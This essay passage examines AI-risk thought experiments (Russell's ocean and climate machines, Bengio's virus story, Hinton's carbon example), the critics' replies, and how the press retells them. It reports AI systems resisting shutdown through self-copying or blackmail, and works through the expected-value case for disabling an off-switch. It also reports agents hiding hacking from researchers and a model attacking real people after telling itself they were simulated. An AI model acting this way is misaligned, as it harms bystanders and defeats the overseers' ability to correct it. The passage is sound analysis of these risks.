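Bengio's two reasons describe different failures. He expects people to state goals in ordinary language, as they do with chatbots, so his machine has to interpret the request, whereas Russell's climate-control machine has an exact target. One failure is that Bengio's machine might try to avoid harm and still misjudge what counts as harm. The other occurs when people stand in the way of the goal, which gives the machine a reason to act against them however well it understands what counts as harm.

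Either failure can occur without the other.

| | People are in the way | People are not in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The machine misjudges what harm is | It removes them by a method it doesn't count as harm | It may hurt them by accident |
| It knows what harm is and obeys a ban on it | It looks for harmless ways around them | It has no reason to hurt them and won't do so by mistake |

Clearer instructions, or a machine that asks what people meant, would fix the misjudgement but not the conflict. A machine that still gains from having fewer people will keep looking for methods the ban doesn't cover, as Russell's machine does when it turns from killing people to persuading them not to have children. To end the conflict, people would have to change the goal or change the facts that make them an obstacle to it, for example by switching to clean energy.

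The virus is a poor example of unclear instructions. Almost any definition of harm would include a deadly epidemic, and Bengio has just assumed that the machine has more emotional intelligence than any human. A better example would be a machine that closes every coal-fired power station at once in midwinter, because people might well have failed to say whether that counted as harm.

Two months after the post, Bengio gave a US Senate subcommittee an account that avoids this difficulty (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). He compared setting a goal to writing a contract, where the other party may understand its spirit and still follow only its letter. Like Russell, he doubted that people could patch every omission one by one, because each patch might come only after major or irreparable harm.

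"Obstacle" is ambiguous too. People might be an obstacle because they burn fuel, or because they might stop the machine. If only the fuel matters, a virus that kills half of humanity removes roughly half of the problem. But if people might stop the machine, killing half of them could be its worst option, since the survivors would have strong reason to destroy it. A virus that leaves many survivors therefore makes sense only if they are unlikely to be able to stop the machine.

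The method is more believable than Russell's catalyst because deadly viruses already exist. In the testimony, Bengio says an autonomous AI might get one by ordering DNA online from biotechnology companies and hiring people to put the pieces together without realising what they were making. In the FAQ, he mentions a safeguard that doesn't depend on the machine's goals, which is to make it harder to order synthetic biology products without registering as a trusted person.

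### Instrumental goals

Bengio imagines an AI that turns most of the planet into computing infrastructure because more computing power would help it with whatever task people set. He uses this as an example of an instrumental goal, one that matters only as a means to another. In the FAQ he lists several instrumental goals that would be useful for almost any task, including self-preservation, power and knowledge. AI safety researchers call these goals convergent because machines with very different final goals would all have reason to pursue them.

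A machine can have a reason to preserve itself even if its objective doesn't include survival, and the reason is stronger on longer jobs. Suppose a machine scores 100 points for finishing a job and none for surviving. Each year there is a one per cent chance that people switch it off, and nothing else can make it fail. If repairing the climate takes 50 years, its chance of finishing is 0.99^50, or about 60 per cent, so its expected score is about 60. Disabling the switch would raise that to 100. On a job that takes a day, disabling the switch would add only about 0.003 points.

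Climate repair suits these stories because it takes so long that even a small yearly chance of interference adds up, though their tellers rarely mention this. A machine could have the same incentive to disable the switch on any other project of that length, and the incentive disappears if disabling it would do more to hinder the machine's goal than to help it.

By January 2026 Bengio was making this argument from experiments. In *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably*, Pomeroy and Whiting's edited interview for the World Economic Forum, he describes AI systems that learn a newer system will replace them. Some might hack other computers to copy themselves, or even blackmail the engineer in charge. He explained that "in order to achieve almost any mission you need to preserve yourself". He didn't use the virus story in the interview and no longer needs it to make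 this point, though he may still use it elsewhere.

Bengio again gives two explanations for why an AI system would try to preserve itself. One is its mission, and the other is a strong survival instinct that he says these systems have because they learn to imitate humans. If the mission is what matters to a system, it should accept a more capable replacement with the same mission, and it has a reason to resist only if the replacement would do something else or do the job worse. A system that has picked up a survival instinct from human writing might resist any replacement, even after finishing its work. Experiments could test which explanation is right by varying what the replacement will do. The result matters because changing the mission would do little about an instinct that came from the training data.

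### When people try to stop the project

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, gives a climate example in its explainer *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. A superintelligent system receives an ambitious geoengineering project, meaning a large, deliberate change to the Earth's climate or environment. It might seriously damage the ecosystem in the process. If people tried to stop it, it might treat their efforts as "a threat to be met", so the conflict comes from their resistance rather than their emissions. The institute's *Our content* page dates the explainer to November 2015, but the example may be later because the institute has since updated the explainer with talks from 2017.

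Like the suffocation in the ocean story, the damage to the ecosystem does nothing to advance the project. The conflict begins when people notice the damage and try to intervene. People threaten this machine if they know how to switch it off, regardless of how much carbon they emit.

| Version | Why people matter to the machine | What would remove its reason to act against them |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean story | They don't | It has no such reason |
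| Climate-control story | They emit carbon dioxide | Replacing fossil fuels |
| Geoengineering project | They may stop it | A machine that accepts being stopped |
| Virus story | They are an "obstacle", for either reason | Whichever fits the reason |

In the popular version on the website Stuff, which belongs with the climate-control story, an agent whose task is to end climate change might eliminate "the species that's producing greenhouse gases".

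Most of the objections to the climate-control story don't apply to the geoengineering example. The example doesn't claim that killing people would fix the climate, so it isn't undermined by the fact that the existing carbon dioxide would stay in the air after everyone died. It requires only that the machine couldn't finish if it were stopped. It also doesn't specify how the machine would respond to the threat of being stopped. The machine might hide what it was doing, or win over the people in charge, without hurting anyone directly.

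The institute compares humanity to ants living where someone wants to build a hydroelectric dam. The builder floods the anthill without hating the ants. The comparison fits the damaged ecosystem but is a poor match for the conflict between people and the machine, because ants can't stop a dam. The builder can ignore the ants, but a machine that predicts that people will interfere has to monitor them closely.

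Some real proposals, such as reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, would make such a conflict likely. People already disagree about whether anyone should try this, so some would probably want to stop a project that was under way. But if they stopped it suddenly, most of the warming it had been preventing would return within a decade or two. A machine whose objective was to keep temperatures down would resist, and many people might take its side. Observers would find it hard to tell whether the machine was protecting the public or only its objective.

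### Hinton's two levels of intelligence

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and later won a Nobel Prize, uses a carbon dioxide example for a different purpose. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports it from an interview with the *Atlantic* that September. Hinton says a moderately intelligent AI tasked with reducing carbon dioxide would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, but a "really smart" one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide to have a better world to live in, and so probably didn't intend this.

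The example therefore concerns a mistake that a more intelligent machine would avoid. Hinton thinks a danger would remain, because a machine could work out its own subgoals, including survival. He says a machine much smarter than people will often take control away from them "because that's the way to get stuff done". Bengio puts the misunderstanding and the conflict into one sentence, but on Hinton's account greater intelligence makes the misunderstanding less likely and may make the conflict worse.

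Hinton also says that AI systems' main concern at present is achieving whatever goal people give them. This is hard to reconcile with the carbon dioxide example, because a machine that cared only about the stated goal could work out that nobody meant it to kill people and still kill them.

Hinton's evidence for the remaining danger was a real incident from July 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He said the agents had instructions to work out how to exploit a software flaw, learned to collaborate, and conspired to hide what they were doing from researchers. The instructions largely explain the hacking but not the deception. The deception is therefore better evidence of a subgoal, though it falls far short of showing that the agents wanted to get rid of anyone.

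He had been worried about subgoals for years. In 2023, MIT Sloan reported his prediction that an AI able to create its own subgoals would quickly realise that "getting more control is a very good subgoal". That spring he also discussed climate change, but as a rival danger whose urgency he compared with AI's. At a conference covered by Fortune (2023), he said that even machines that can't pull levers themselves "can certainly get us to pull levers".

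### Bengio's system without goals

If the trouble comes from machines that pursue goals, one answer is to build one without goals. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio writes that the safest AI he can imagine has "no agency at all, only a scientific understanding of the world". It would answer questions and leave any action to people. In the FAQ, he says its answers would approximate Bayesian posteriors, which give the probability that each possible answer is right, given the question and all the available evidence.

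Russell wants a machine that acts for people while remaining unsure what they want, whereas Bengio wants one that only tells people what is likely to be true. If asked whether a new catalyst would use up the atmosphere's oxygen, Bengio's system might put the chance at 97 per cent. It would have no reason to distort the figure, because it has no goal that the answer could help or hinder.

This would deal with both failures in the virus story. People can't be an obstacle to a system that isn't trying to achieve anything in the world. If such a system misunderstands a question about the climate, the immediate result is a bad answer rather than an epidemic. People could still act on the bad answer, or fail to ask about the oxygen.

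A truthful answer can also be dangerous. Someone who wants to kill people could ask how to make the virus, and nothing in a system designed only to answer truthfully would make it refuse. Partly for this reason, Bengio wants to restrict access to superhuman systems until their makers can show that the systems are safe.

He also concedes that such a system would be easy to turn into an agent. A programmer can write a wrapper, a program that asks the system how to achieve a goal, carries out the answer, and then asks what to do next. Auto-GPT did this with ChatGPT in 2023. The combined program has a goal, and with it all the instrumental goals, even though the question-answering system has not changed. Bengio concludes that a recipe for safe AI is not enough without a way to prevent people from ignoring it.

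Bengio's current plan allows for some agents. His non-profit, LawZero, backs Scientist AI, which Pomeroy and Whiting describe as a project to build a system whose only objective is to answer truthfully. In the short term, such a system could police other AI systems. In the long run, he thinks people could build systems that act in the world but have "a kind of internal inhibition" against doing things that could go against people's wishes.

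That would make the system more useful, but it brings back the problem of defining harm. An inhibition based on predicted harm would easily stop the virus. It would have more trouble with a campaign to persuade people to have fewer children, which some people would call harm and others good climate policy. A truthful system could predict how many fewer children would be born, but people would still have to decide whether that was a harm it should prevent.

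## The objection that a superintelligent machine would know better

Several critics of these stories think that any machine clever enough to re-engineer the climate would also be too sensible to do it by killing people, though some of their reasons conflict. If they are right, Russell's and Bengio's remedies are unnecessary.

### Mitchell's argument

Replying to Russell in the New York Times in 2019, Mitchell, in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, quoted the climate-control story and objected to the machine in it. Bostrom had defined superintelligence as far surpassing the best human brains in practically every field, including wisdom and social skills. Yet the machine in the story has no common sense. Mitchell thinks nothing could be like that, for these reasons:

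1. Human intelligence is an integrated system, and its emotions, desires and sense of self can't easily be separated from the rest.
2. The same will be true of any machine with general intelligence.
3. People will therefore not be able to insert objectives into such a machine. Its objectives will develop along with its intelligence, through its place in human society and culture.
4. Common sense, values and social judgment will restrain the machine as it pursues those objectives.

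She states the claim about human intelligence as fact, and few people would dispute it. The argument depends on extending it to machines, and she qualifies that step with "I can't prove it, but I believe". Her reason is that human intelligence evolved largely so that people could live in groups. The emotions and biases that look like defects may be what makes people generally intelligent, rather than brilliant at one thing. The other two steps are predictions, and she gives no separate evidence for them.

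Her only argument specifically about machines comes from Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "perhaps not". A person's neurons do elaborate calculations all the time, but the person can't use them directly to add up a grocery bill. A thinking program might likewise have no access to the fast arithmetic in its own hardware. This is a reason to doubt that a machine would combine human flexibility with a computer's precision, but it has little to do with values. It also doesn't limit the machine much, since a program that can't add fast can use a calculator, as people do.

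The last step of Mitchell's argument also doesn't follow from the others. She needs to show that the machine would acquire decent values, but her argument supports only the claim that it would acquire some values. Con artists have excellent social judgment and use it against their victims. Plenty of tyrants grew up in human society with emotions, desires and a strong sense of self. In the version of the climate-control story where the machine persuades everyone not to have children, it would need more social skill than any human has ever had.

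Mitchell has kept to her conclusion. In February 2021 she debated Russell on whether the quest for true AI is a great existential risk (announced in Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021). In June 2023 she again opposed a motion that AI poses an existential threat, this time alongside Yann LeCun of Meta and against Bengio (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023).

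Her argument for the conclusion changed between the two debates. She had presented the inseparability of intelligence and values as a belief she couldn't prove. In a December 2022 Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, she writes that nothing in current psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence that has no goals until somebody gives it some. That puts the burden of proof on Russell. But those sciences study humans and other animals, which all evolved to have goals, so they were unlikely to find an intelligence without any. She also says that people cannot even define the alignment problem without a better theory of intelligence. This is a reason to be unsure whether the machine in the story is possible, but it isn't enough reason to stop worrying about it.

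### Brooks and Pinker

The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a narrower claim, which Russell quotes and responds to in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. Brooks argues that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society to achieve its goals "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems" for people. This requires no theory about emotions or upbringing, and it is probably true, because subverting a society would take detailed knowledge of what people want and what they will resist. However, the claim is only about what the machine would understand. Brooks would need a further reason to think that a machine that understood the problems would stop causing them.

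The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the stories are self-refuting. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he discusses several, including one in which an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. He argues that such stories require designers who are gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people meant. Pinker considers the ability to balance conflicting goals and interpret a speaker's intent part of intelligence itself, rather than a feature engineers might forget to add.

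Pinker's view of intelligence is nearly the opposite of Mitchell's. He holds that goals are separate from intelligence, since "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and he uses this to argue that a clever machine need not want to dominate anybody. Mitchell thinks intelligence and goals are inseparable, which would defeat that argument. But if Pinker is right, a very clever machine could have almost any goal, and its only goal could be a particular level of carbon dioxide.

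Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell debated this objection on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). Russell complained that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean behaving the way we would like, which makes the problem disappear by definition. Pinker went on to say that a powerful optimiser pursuing a single goal would be "self-evidently unintelligent".

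Pinker pointed out that engineers give even a car more than one goal. They make it go fast, but they also fit brakes, a steering wheel and a catalytic converter. Russell called the number of goals a red herring, because a machine with many goals still has to combine them into one ranking of possible futures. In the earlier example of the crushed rock and the catalyst, the machine combined two goals, restoring the pH and doing it quickly, into a single score that still left out oxygen.

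Pinker's complaint about foolish designers is separate, because it would apply even to a machine that understood nothing. One of Russell's two replies was that testing is less reliable than it sounds. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a fault in its arithmetic. A machine that acts on the whole world would be far harder to test.

Russell also described an exchange he'd had with LeCun on Facebook. LeCun had said there was no real risk, because nobody with any sense would give a powerful system the wrong objective and then release it worldwide. Russell asked about maximising clicks. LeCun said Facebook had stopped doing that years ago, and when Russell asked why, he said it was the wrong objective. So competent engineers had done what LeCun thought only a fool would do. They had also noticed the mistake and changed the objective, as Pinker would expect. How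 reassuring this is depends on whether anyone can still make changes after the first serious mistake.

### Knowing about a problem and minding it

Russell answers Brooks that a machine may be well aware that its plan causes problems for people, but that those problems are "none of its concern". If the best way to achieve a goal harms people, the goal must have left out something they value. He compares the machine to a self-driving car, which won't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it becomes a better driver.

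The rock and the catalyst show how this works. When the objective left out oxygen, the catalyst beat the rock by 99 points to 80. Now let p be the machine's estimate of the chance that the catalyst will do something people would hate, and let W be the number of points the objective subtracts if it does. The catalyst's expected score becomes

99 − pW

and the machine prefers the rock only if pW is more than 19. If W is 1,000, the machine rejects the catalyst as soon as it puts the chance above 1.9 per cent. If W is 10, it goes ahead even when it is certain, and if W is zero, p makes no difference at all. A more intelligent machine will have a more accurate p. Brooks and Pinker give good reasons to expect that, but they would also have to show that intelligence raises W.

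Russell goes further and calls such behaviour "inevitable" given the way Brooks sets up the case. This is a fair reply to Brooks, who supposes that people have set the machine's goals, but it is less effective against Mitchell, who denies that a general intelligence would have goals of that kind. Russell notes that reinforcement learning algorithms accept any reward signal. This shows that engineers can start a learning system with any goal, but not that the system could become generally intelligent while keeping it.

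Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, base a formal objection on this gap. The usual argument for catastrophe, as they reconstruct it, has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. Escaping human control, in the first premise, takes general intelligence of the human sort, while the second premise concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal.

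They then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. A machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people sometimes do, so it might not keep a bizarre goal. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might resemble AlphaZero, which is superhuman at chess but knows nothing about the world outside the board.

Reflection wouldn't necessarily lead a machine to give up a harmful goal, though. People who give up a goal usually do so because it conflicts with something else they care about. A machine that cared only about the acidity of seawater could reflect on its goal indefinitely and find no reason to reject it. Müller and Cannon also accept that a purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. The ocean example requires little more than such an AI. The machine has to be superb at chemistry and able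 to release the catalyst, but it doesn't have to outwit anybody.

### Three different failures

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "intelligent". According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a blog post about the 2021 debate, Mitchell said that it would be a mistake to call a machine superhumanly intelligent if it burned up all the energy in the universe to do some simple task. The post suggests that she was talking about something like helpfulness, and Russell about the power to influence the future. People can use the word either way, but their choice doesn't change the danger, which depends on whether a machine could have that power without being helpful.

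It also helps to be clear about what has gone wrong in the story, since there are at least three possibilities.

| What has gone wrong | Example | What would happen if people explained what they meant |
|---|---|---|
| The machine misunderstands the request | It cuts emissions by turning off the heating in winter, thinking people won't mind | It would change its plan |
| It understands the request but doesn't care | It knows people need oxygen, but its objective covers only seawater | Nothing |
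| It never received the intended goal | Training rewarded something that only resembled what people wanted | Nothing, until somebody changed the training |

Mitchell's Quanta column has a good example of a machine that never received the intended goal. A programmer wanted his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions with the front bumper, and it learned to drive backwards. It would be odd to say that the Roomba misunderstood him, because it had only the rewards and penalties to learn from.

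A machine can understand people perfectly and still fail in this way. A comment on the blog post gives the example of someone who learns that their parents wanted them to want something different, understands exactly what the parents had in mind, and carries on as before. Likewise, an AI that is good at working out what people mean from what they say would not automatically have a reason to correct its own goals to match.

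This means one of Mitchell's premises also works against her. She argues that people won't be able to simply insert goals into a general intelligence. That is an objection to how Russell words his story, in which people give the machine a job and it pursues exactly that. But if people can't insert goals, they can't insert good ones either, and would have to rely on the machine's upbringing to produce them.

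### What current models suggest

The column begins with DWIM ("Do What I Mean"), a command on an old computer that Mitchell once used. If she mistyped an instruction, she could enter DWIM and the computer would guess what she had intended, often correctly. Today's language models are much better at this. A model asked to fix the climate will discuss clean power and carbon removal, and it can also explain why killing everyone would not count as a fix.

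The idea that a very capable machine would misunderstand the request now looks weak, so Mitchell and Pinker were partly right. Language models picked up a good deal of common sense from human writing, without anyone having to list every ordinary assumption. That helps Russell's remedy too, since a machine that is unsure what people want has to be able to interpret what they say. But Mitchell also expected common sense and values to hold a machine back when it pursues its objectives, and the evidence on that is less encouraging.

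The most direct evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (AISI, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. The attacks caused no real-world harm. AISI's researchers then studied how the model behaved in simulations of the same situation.

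*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the more evidence the model had that its target was a real and unrelated person, the more often it said, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and outside the task, but its attack rate stayed the same. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that this would hurt real people.

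When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. The instruction made a large difference, even though the facts that would justify it had made none. One might expect this from a system whose training gave much more weight to instructions than to the people they protect. The result also gives some support to prohibitions, which Russell regards as hopeless in the long run, but a ban that fails 3 times in 25 would not be reliable enough to protect the world's oxygen.

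While working on the task, Mythos 5 often told itself that the people it was attacking were simulated, and its reasons for thinking so were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning". In terms of the formula, the model may have been using a p that was much too low, even though it gave a sensible one when asked directly. A machine that gave other people no weight would not need such an excuse, so the findings are not a clear case of a machine that knows and doesn't care.

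In many other attacks, the models didn't mention harm to anyone. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that led to an attack included explicit reasoning about harm.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the job. If so, the models make excuses because they never received quite the goal their makers intended. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers had no detailed information about the training. They also studied only cybersecurity tasks, and the reasoning a model writes down may not be what drives its behaviour.

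The evidence from newer models is mixed. Anthropic, which investigated a similar incident of its own, considers Mythos 5 an outlier and reports that biased reasoning has decreased across its released models over time. Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, did not attack in the recreated incident. This would support the view that more capable machines behave better, but Järviniemi and colleagues are reluctant to draw that conclusion because the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to identify the scenario as an alignment test. Among OpenAI's models, the more capable ones attacked more often. The main reason several models gave for not completing an attack was that it was impractical, rather than that it was wrong.

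None of these systems is a superintelligence, and Mitchell could reply, perhaps correctly, that real general intelligence would make a machine's behaviour match its judgment. But if she won't call a machine generally intelligent until its values restrain it, her claim is true by definition, and we can't use it to judge how dangerous machines that don't meet that definition could become.

### Which readings the objection defeats

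The objection succeeds against any reading in which the machine thinks it is giving people what they want. Russell's wording, as Mitchell quotes it, invites that reading because the machine "believes the solution is" to reduce the population to zero, as if it had misunderstood the assignment. If he had written that the machine's score was highest with nobody left, she would have had much less to object to. Hinton has in effect accepted the objection for his carbon dioxide example, since he thinks a really smart machine would understand what people meant. The objection also refutes the part of Bengio's virus story that depends on unclear instructions about harm, but not the part in which people are an obstacle.

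The objection hardly affects the ocean story. In Russell's account, the machine could know exactly how people would feel about suffocating and still release the catalyst, because its objective covers only the sea. The critics would have to show that nobody could build a machine this capable with an objective this narrow. Mitchell believes that but hasn't shown it, and Pinker's own separation of intelligence from goals suggests that such a machine is possible.

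The stories are less convincing as forecasts, mainly because of Pinker's point about testing and correction rather than what the machine would understand. Russell conceded much of this in their debate. He said he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because people would probably get early warnings and either solve the problem or restrict the technology. He wanted to talk about the danger so that people would respond this way.

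The objection does make the stories look dated in one respect. Training shapes what a language model pursues, and the model interprets a user's request in that light rather than adopting it as its objective. Adding "and don't use up the oxygen" to the request might well help, as the order not to attack did, but it wouldn't repair a fault in the training. In an ocean story for these systems, the machine could explain why people need to breathe but would use up the oxygen anyway because training had taught it to finish the job, perhaps after persuading itself that the people were simulated.

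## How journalists, reviewers and explainers retell the stories

Many readers meet these stories second-hand, in a sentence or two of a magazine explainer or book review. Ten retellings from 2019 to 2026 are surprisingly faithful. The machine doesn't hate anyone in any of them, and five explicitly rule out malice. The writers are less careful about the remedies, and about whether the machine kills people in order to reach its goal or as a side effect of pursuing it.

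The ten retellings came from web searches for the stories and for coverage of Russell's book and lectures. They are not a representative sample. The searches probably favoured careful writers, because a retelling that credits Russell and keeps his details is easier to find than one that garbles them.

### Ten retellings side by side

Three pieces retell the ocean story: *Raging robots, hapless humans*, Leslie's 2019 review of *Human Compatible* in Nature; *AI from Superintelligence to ChatGPT*, a 2022 Works in Progress essay on recent advances in AI; and Open Culture's *How will AI change the world* (2022), which introduces an animation that the education channel TED-Ed adapted from an interview with Russell. Three more retell the climate-control story: Wells' piece for Inverse; Sputnik's *'Stakes Couldn’t Be Higher'* (2023); and The Week's *AI*, an explainer from mid-2023.

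Mannie (2023) quotes Bengio's virus story for the Canadian broadcaster Global News, and Ma reports Hinton's carbon dioxide example for Fortune. The Week's *Could artificial superintelligence spell the end of humanity?*, which appeared by November 2025, and a column by Koch, which appeared by January 2026, each include a version of the cancer story. Russell pairs that story with the ocean story in his book.

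| Retelling | Original | Request | Means | Harm | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 2019 | Ocean | Make the oceans less acidic | Not explained | People suffocate | Such a machine isn't intelligent |
| Wells, 2019 | Climate-control | Return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels | Getting rid of people, or persuading them to have fewer children | The end of humanity | People and machines need shared values |
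| Open Culture, December 2022 | Ocean | Make the oceans less acidic | A reaction that uses a quarter of the oxygen | People die over several hours | A machine shouldn't be certain of its objective |
| Works in Progress, December 2022 | Ocean | Combat acidification | A reaction that uses most of the oxygen | People and animals suffocate | Pursuing a goal regardless of cost does harm |
| Sputnik, May 2023 | Climate-control | Solve climate change | Wiping people out | The end of humanity | A powerful AI could escape control |
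| Mannie, June 2023 | Virus | Fix climate change | A virus | Mass death | A poorly defined goal can backfire |
| The Week, mid-2023 | Climate-control | Solve climate change | Killing everyone to halt emissions | The end of humanity | AI can reach a goal in a way nobody wanted |
| The Week, by November 2025 | Cancer | Fight cancer | Eliminating all life | The end of all life | AI needs proper constraints |
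| Koch, by January 2026 | Cancer | Cure cancer as fast as possible | Giving everyone tumours, to run trials | Everyone has cancer | People can't specify objectives perfectly |
| Ma, September 2026 | Hinton's example | Reduce carbon dioxide | Getting rid of people | The end of humanity | A really smart AI would know people didn't mean this |

Six kinds of change seem likely when people retell a story like this. The last row of the next table adds a seventh, which turned out to be one of the most common.

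| Change | How often | Effect on the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Altered quantity | 1 of 3 | None |
| No failed prohibition | 3 of 4 | Leaves the obvious fix unanswered |
| Lost or replaced remedy | 5 of 9 | None if lost, but a replacement can contradict it |
| Hatred or another added motive | 0 of 10 | Would destroy it |
| Two stories merged | 1 of 10 | None in this case |
| Missing source | 2 of 10 | None, but readers can't check the story |
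| Means and side effect confused | 5 of 10 | Keeps the general point but obscures what would help |

The totals differ because not every retelling could go wrong in every way. Only the ocean story has a quantity that a writer could change. A writer can omit a failed prohibition, such as the ban on killing that the climate machine gets around, only if Russell included one. He included none in the cancer story or in the book's ocean passage, which Leslie was reviewing and Works in Progress follows closely. The count of remedies covers what each writer says alongside the story. It leaves out Leslie, who was disputing the story rather than explaining it.

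### Quantities and missing sources

Works in Progress keeps almost everything from the story in *Human Compatible*, including the catalyst and the restored pH, but it changes the oxygen loss from a quarter to "most" and has animals suffocate along with the people. Neither change affects the point of the story, since the machine still does its job and still gives the air no weight. "Most" also happens to be much closer to the loss that would kill everyone. Understating the loss could have ruined the story, because nobody would have noticed if a hundredth of the oxygen had disappeared.

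The lesson in the Works in Progress essay is a little looser than Russell's. Its concern is "harms they haven't been designed to avoid", which a reader could take as advice to design systems that avoid more harms. That would mean writing a longer list, the approach Russell rejects. Mentioning the fish and the seaweed would have prevented this reading, but Russell added those in the later interview.

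Open Culture quotes Russell instead of paraphrasing him, so it correctly reports that the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and that people die over several hours. Wells and Mannie also give the story in its teller's own words, and all three accounts keep the request, the means and the harm unchanged. Works in Progress, Sputnik and The Week's 2023 explainer paraphrase, and each changes at least one of those parts.

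Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet, shortened the climate-control story the most, to a single sentence in which an AI asked to solve climate change might do so by wiping out humanity. Its report omits the carbon dioxide target and doesn't name the interviewer, saying only that Russell spoke to "media". Freeman (2023), in *AI pioneer warns UK is failing to protect against ‘existential threat’*, published the day before Sputnik's report with many of the same quotations, identifies the interviewer as The Times. Freeman doesn't mention the climate example, so The Times is its likely source, but this isn't certain.

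Freeman quotes Russell's admission that the field was so enthralled by the idea of creating intelligence that "we didn't think about what that intelligence was going to be for". That oversight is what went wrong in the climate-control story, which Freeman doesn't tell. Sputnik tells the story but omits the explanation, so readers need both reports for a complete account.

Sputnik's version is faithful in that people set the task and clearly didn't want to die for it. But the sentence comes in an article about "unbridled" AI that evades human control, shortly after a comparison with a superior alien civilisation, so a reader would most naturally conclude that the machine had escaped. Only someone who already knew the story's point would see that the machine was doing what people told it to, and that they had told it the wrong thing. Sputnik follows the story with Russell's remark that a machine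 whose only purpose isn't to benefit humans is a competitor. That helps a little, though it leaves out the uncertainty that his remedy depends on.

The Week's 2023 explainer tells the climate story without crediting anyone. It quotes Tom Chivers, who wrote a book about the threat from AI, as saying that the machine does exactly what you wanted, "but not in the way you wanted it to". This differs slightly from Russell's point that people ask for the wrong thing. In Chivers's wording, they ask for the right thing and the machine picks a bad method, so someone who accepts his version might try to fix the method, for example by forbidding it.

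The same explainer, in The Week, accidentally fixes a weakness in Russell's story. Its machine is looking for the fastest way to halt emissions. Killing everyone would do that, but it would not restore the old level of carbon dioxide, which is the goal in Russell's story. However, the explainer also calls the story a more plausible "real-world scenario" than the paper-clip machine. That presents an illustration as something much closer to a forecast, without the extra argument that a forecast needs.

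### Prohibitions and remedies

Wells is the only one of the four who includes the part where the machine gets around a ban on killing by persuading people to have fewer children. Sputnik and The Week leave it out, so their readers may well wonder why nobody just tells the machine not to kill. The journalists may not be at fault, since Russell (2019) also skipped this part when he told the story in the New York Times and went straight to the objection that people could switch the machine off.

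Wells then turns to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from 1942. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm, which is stricter than Russell's ban on killing but the same kind of rule. Wells notes that the laws go wrong in Asimov's own fiction, and blames this on the need for humans and robots to agree on what harm is and whether one harm can outweigh another. On this reading, the climate-control story is a dilemma, because climate change harms people and so does eliminating them. Russell's machine faces no such dilemma, because its objective concerns only the concentration of a gas and includes neither harm.

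Wells sees a different problem, so the article offers a different solution, *Ethically Aligned Design*. This 290-page report on values and ethical goals for AI comes from an initiative of the engineering organisation IEEE and has contributors from many cultures. John Havens, the initiative's director, told Inverse that experts had created the report and more experts had edited it, and he called it a "syllabus".

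If a catalogue like that became a machine's fixed objective, it would be the kind of long, incomplete list that Russell warns about. But a machine that was uncertain about what people want could treat the 290 pages as evidence, which would be useful even where they were incomplete or wrong.

Russell addressed Asimov directly in his 2021 Reith Lectures, an annual BBC radio series. According to *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, a summary on a socialist website, the EU asked him whether Asimov's three laws could become law. He replied that they were illogical and unworkable, and proposed three principles of his own. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021) nevertheless treats the principles as a deliberate echo of Asimov. The two sets have little in common apart from their number, because Asimov's laws give a robot its orders, while Russell's principles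 describe a machine that has to find out what people want.

The later explainer from The Week is the only retelling that reverses the lesson. It quotes a warning that an AI created to fight cancer, "without proper constraints", might eliminate all biological life because nothing would then get cancer again. This implies that proper constraints would make the machine safe. The Week then suggests training AI to prioritize human-like morals. That is a more serious proposal, but it isn't Russell's, and it doesn't correct the impression that somebody merely forgot a rule.

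This version also looks like a merger of two stories. In Russell's cancer story, the machine gives people tumours because it needs patients for its trials. Here it succeeds by getting rid of everyone who could have the disease, much as the climate-control machine gets rid of everyone who emits carbon dioxide. Whoever came up with this version may never have read Russell. The merger doesn't weaken the example, because the machine still does exactly what its objective rewards, but three words about constraints do.

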